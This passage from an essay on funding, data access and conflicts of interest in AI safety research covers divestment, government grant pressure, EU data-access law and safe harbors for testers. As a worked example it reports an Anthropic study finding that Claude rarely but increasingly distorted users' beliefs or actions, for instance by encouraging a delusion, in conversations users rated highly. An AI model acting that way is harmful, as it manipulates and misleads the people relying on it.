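Divestment lets a foundation keep funding safety research without profiting when that research reassures investors, though its staff's friendships and reputations can still create conflicts of interest. But the foundation misses any later rise in the shares it sells. If it sells $1 billion of AI shares and the price then doubles, it has $1 billion less to give away than if it had kept them. Coefficient's policy covers only future investments, which are much easier to give up than shares that have already risen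 greatly in value.

### Why public money is not neutral

Governments also have interests that can change which questions get studied. In March 2025, WIRED reported that the American standards agency NIST had sent new instructions to scientists working with its AI safety institute. NIST had dropped the terms "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the instructions and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias".

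Governments can also use grants to put pressure on whole universities. Academics who signed an *Open letter on threats to free expression* accused the Trump administration of doing this. Many of them depend on federal funding, so they have an interest in the matter, but a judge later agreed with part of the complaint, ruling in September 2025 that the government had illegally cut off more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard.

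Public money still helps balance industry funding, because its biases differ from those of a company or a foundation with AI shares. It is safest when scientists outside the government choose the projects and grants last longer than one minister's time in office. A research group funded by two governments and an unrelated foundation can displease any one of them without losing all its funding.

### Legal access to data and models

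Even independently funded researchers depend on a company if only it has the data they need. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. This right applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. Researchers apply to a national regulator to study risks such as harm to children or elections. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and publish the results free of charge.

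The detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect on 29 October 2025. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it doesn't have the final say. Researchers also have a separate right to data that is already public, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

The law is less helpful for AI safety research. It covers a chatbot only if it is, or is part of, a designated platform or search engine. ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in 2025, which is enough to qualify by size. But the law is designed for studying services the public already uses, and it would not let a university test an unreleased model.

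A company can also close the accounts of researchers who test its public models, or sue them for breaking its terms of use. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbor*, a promise by companies not to do either to researchers who test in good faith and report problems responsibly. That October the United States government declined to exempt such testing from copyright law, partly because it thought other rules were the main obstacle.

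In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects companies with security researchers, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. This is progress, but adoption is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can decline. A law could protect researchers whether or not a company agrees, though it would have to distinguish them from attackers who claim to be testing.

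### Five questions for a funded study

A reader can judge a funded study by asking five questions:

1. Who paid, and where did the payer's money come from? This includes salaries, shares and free use of models.
2. Who controlled access to the data and the decision to publish?
3. What result would have hurt the funder, and could the study have found it?
4. Can someone without the funder's permission repeat the work?
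5. What obvious question did the researchers leave out?

The answers show which parts of a study need the most checking. A bad answer to the first question matters much less if the answer to the fourth is yes.

A company paper from January 2026, *Who's in Charge?* by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain and colleagues, is a good test. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, for example by encouraging a delusion of persecution. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the problem had grown over time, and users rated the risky conversations more highly than others.

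Anthropic paid salaries, held the data and could have kept the paper private. The study could have found a high rate, which would have hurt the company. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the conversations. The researchers also didn't compare Claude with rival chatbots or follow users to see whether they came to harm. The two unwelcome findings, which Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate, therefore deserve more trust than the reassuringly low rate, which depends on how the researchers defined "severe". Even that low rate, at one in 1,000, would mean 1,000 risky conversations in every million.

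Kumar's essay is a second case, this one supported by foundation money. Kumar discloses a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation, and says he has taken no money from the AI industry. The essay is an argument about research rather than a safety experiment, but it depends on the factual claim that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative. He published it on a blog and needed no company's data. Neither funder has an obvious stake in whether AI ethics is too critical, although he is enthusiastic about AI and would like the field to be less hostile.

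Anyone could check his main claim by drawing 200 recent papers at random and having people who don't know who wrote them classify each as favourable, critical or neutral. If 160 were critical, the true share would probably be between 74% and 85%. The essay doesn't report how often lawmakers and journalists use each kind of paper, which is the question Callender raised. That omission is therefore a much bigger reason to doubt the essay than its funding, which is a small one.
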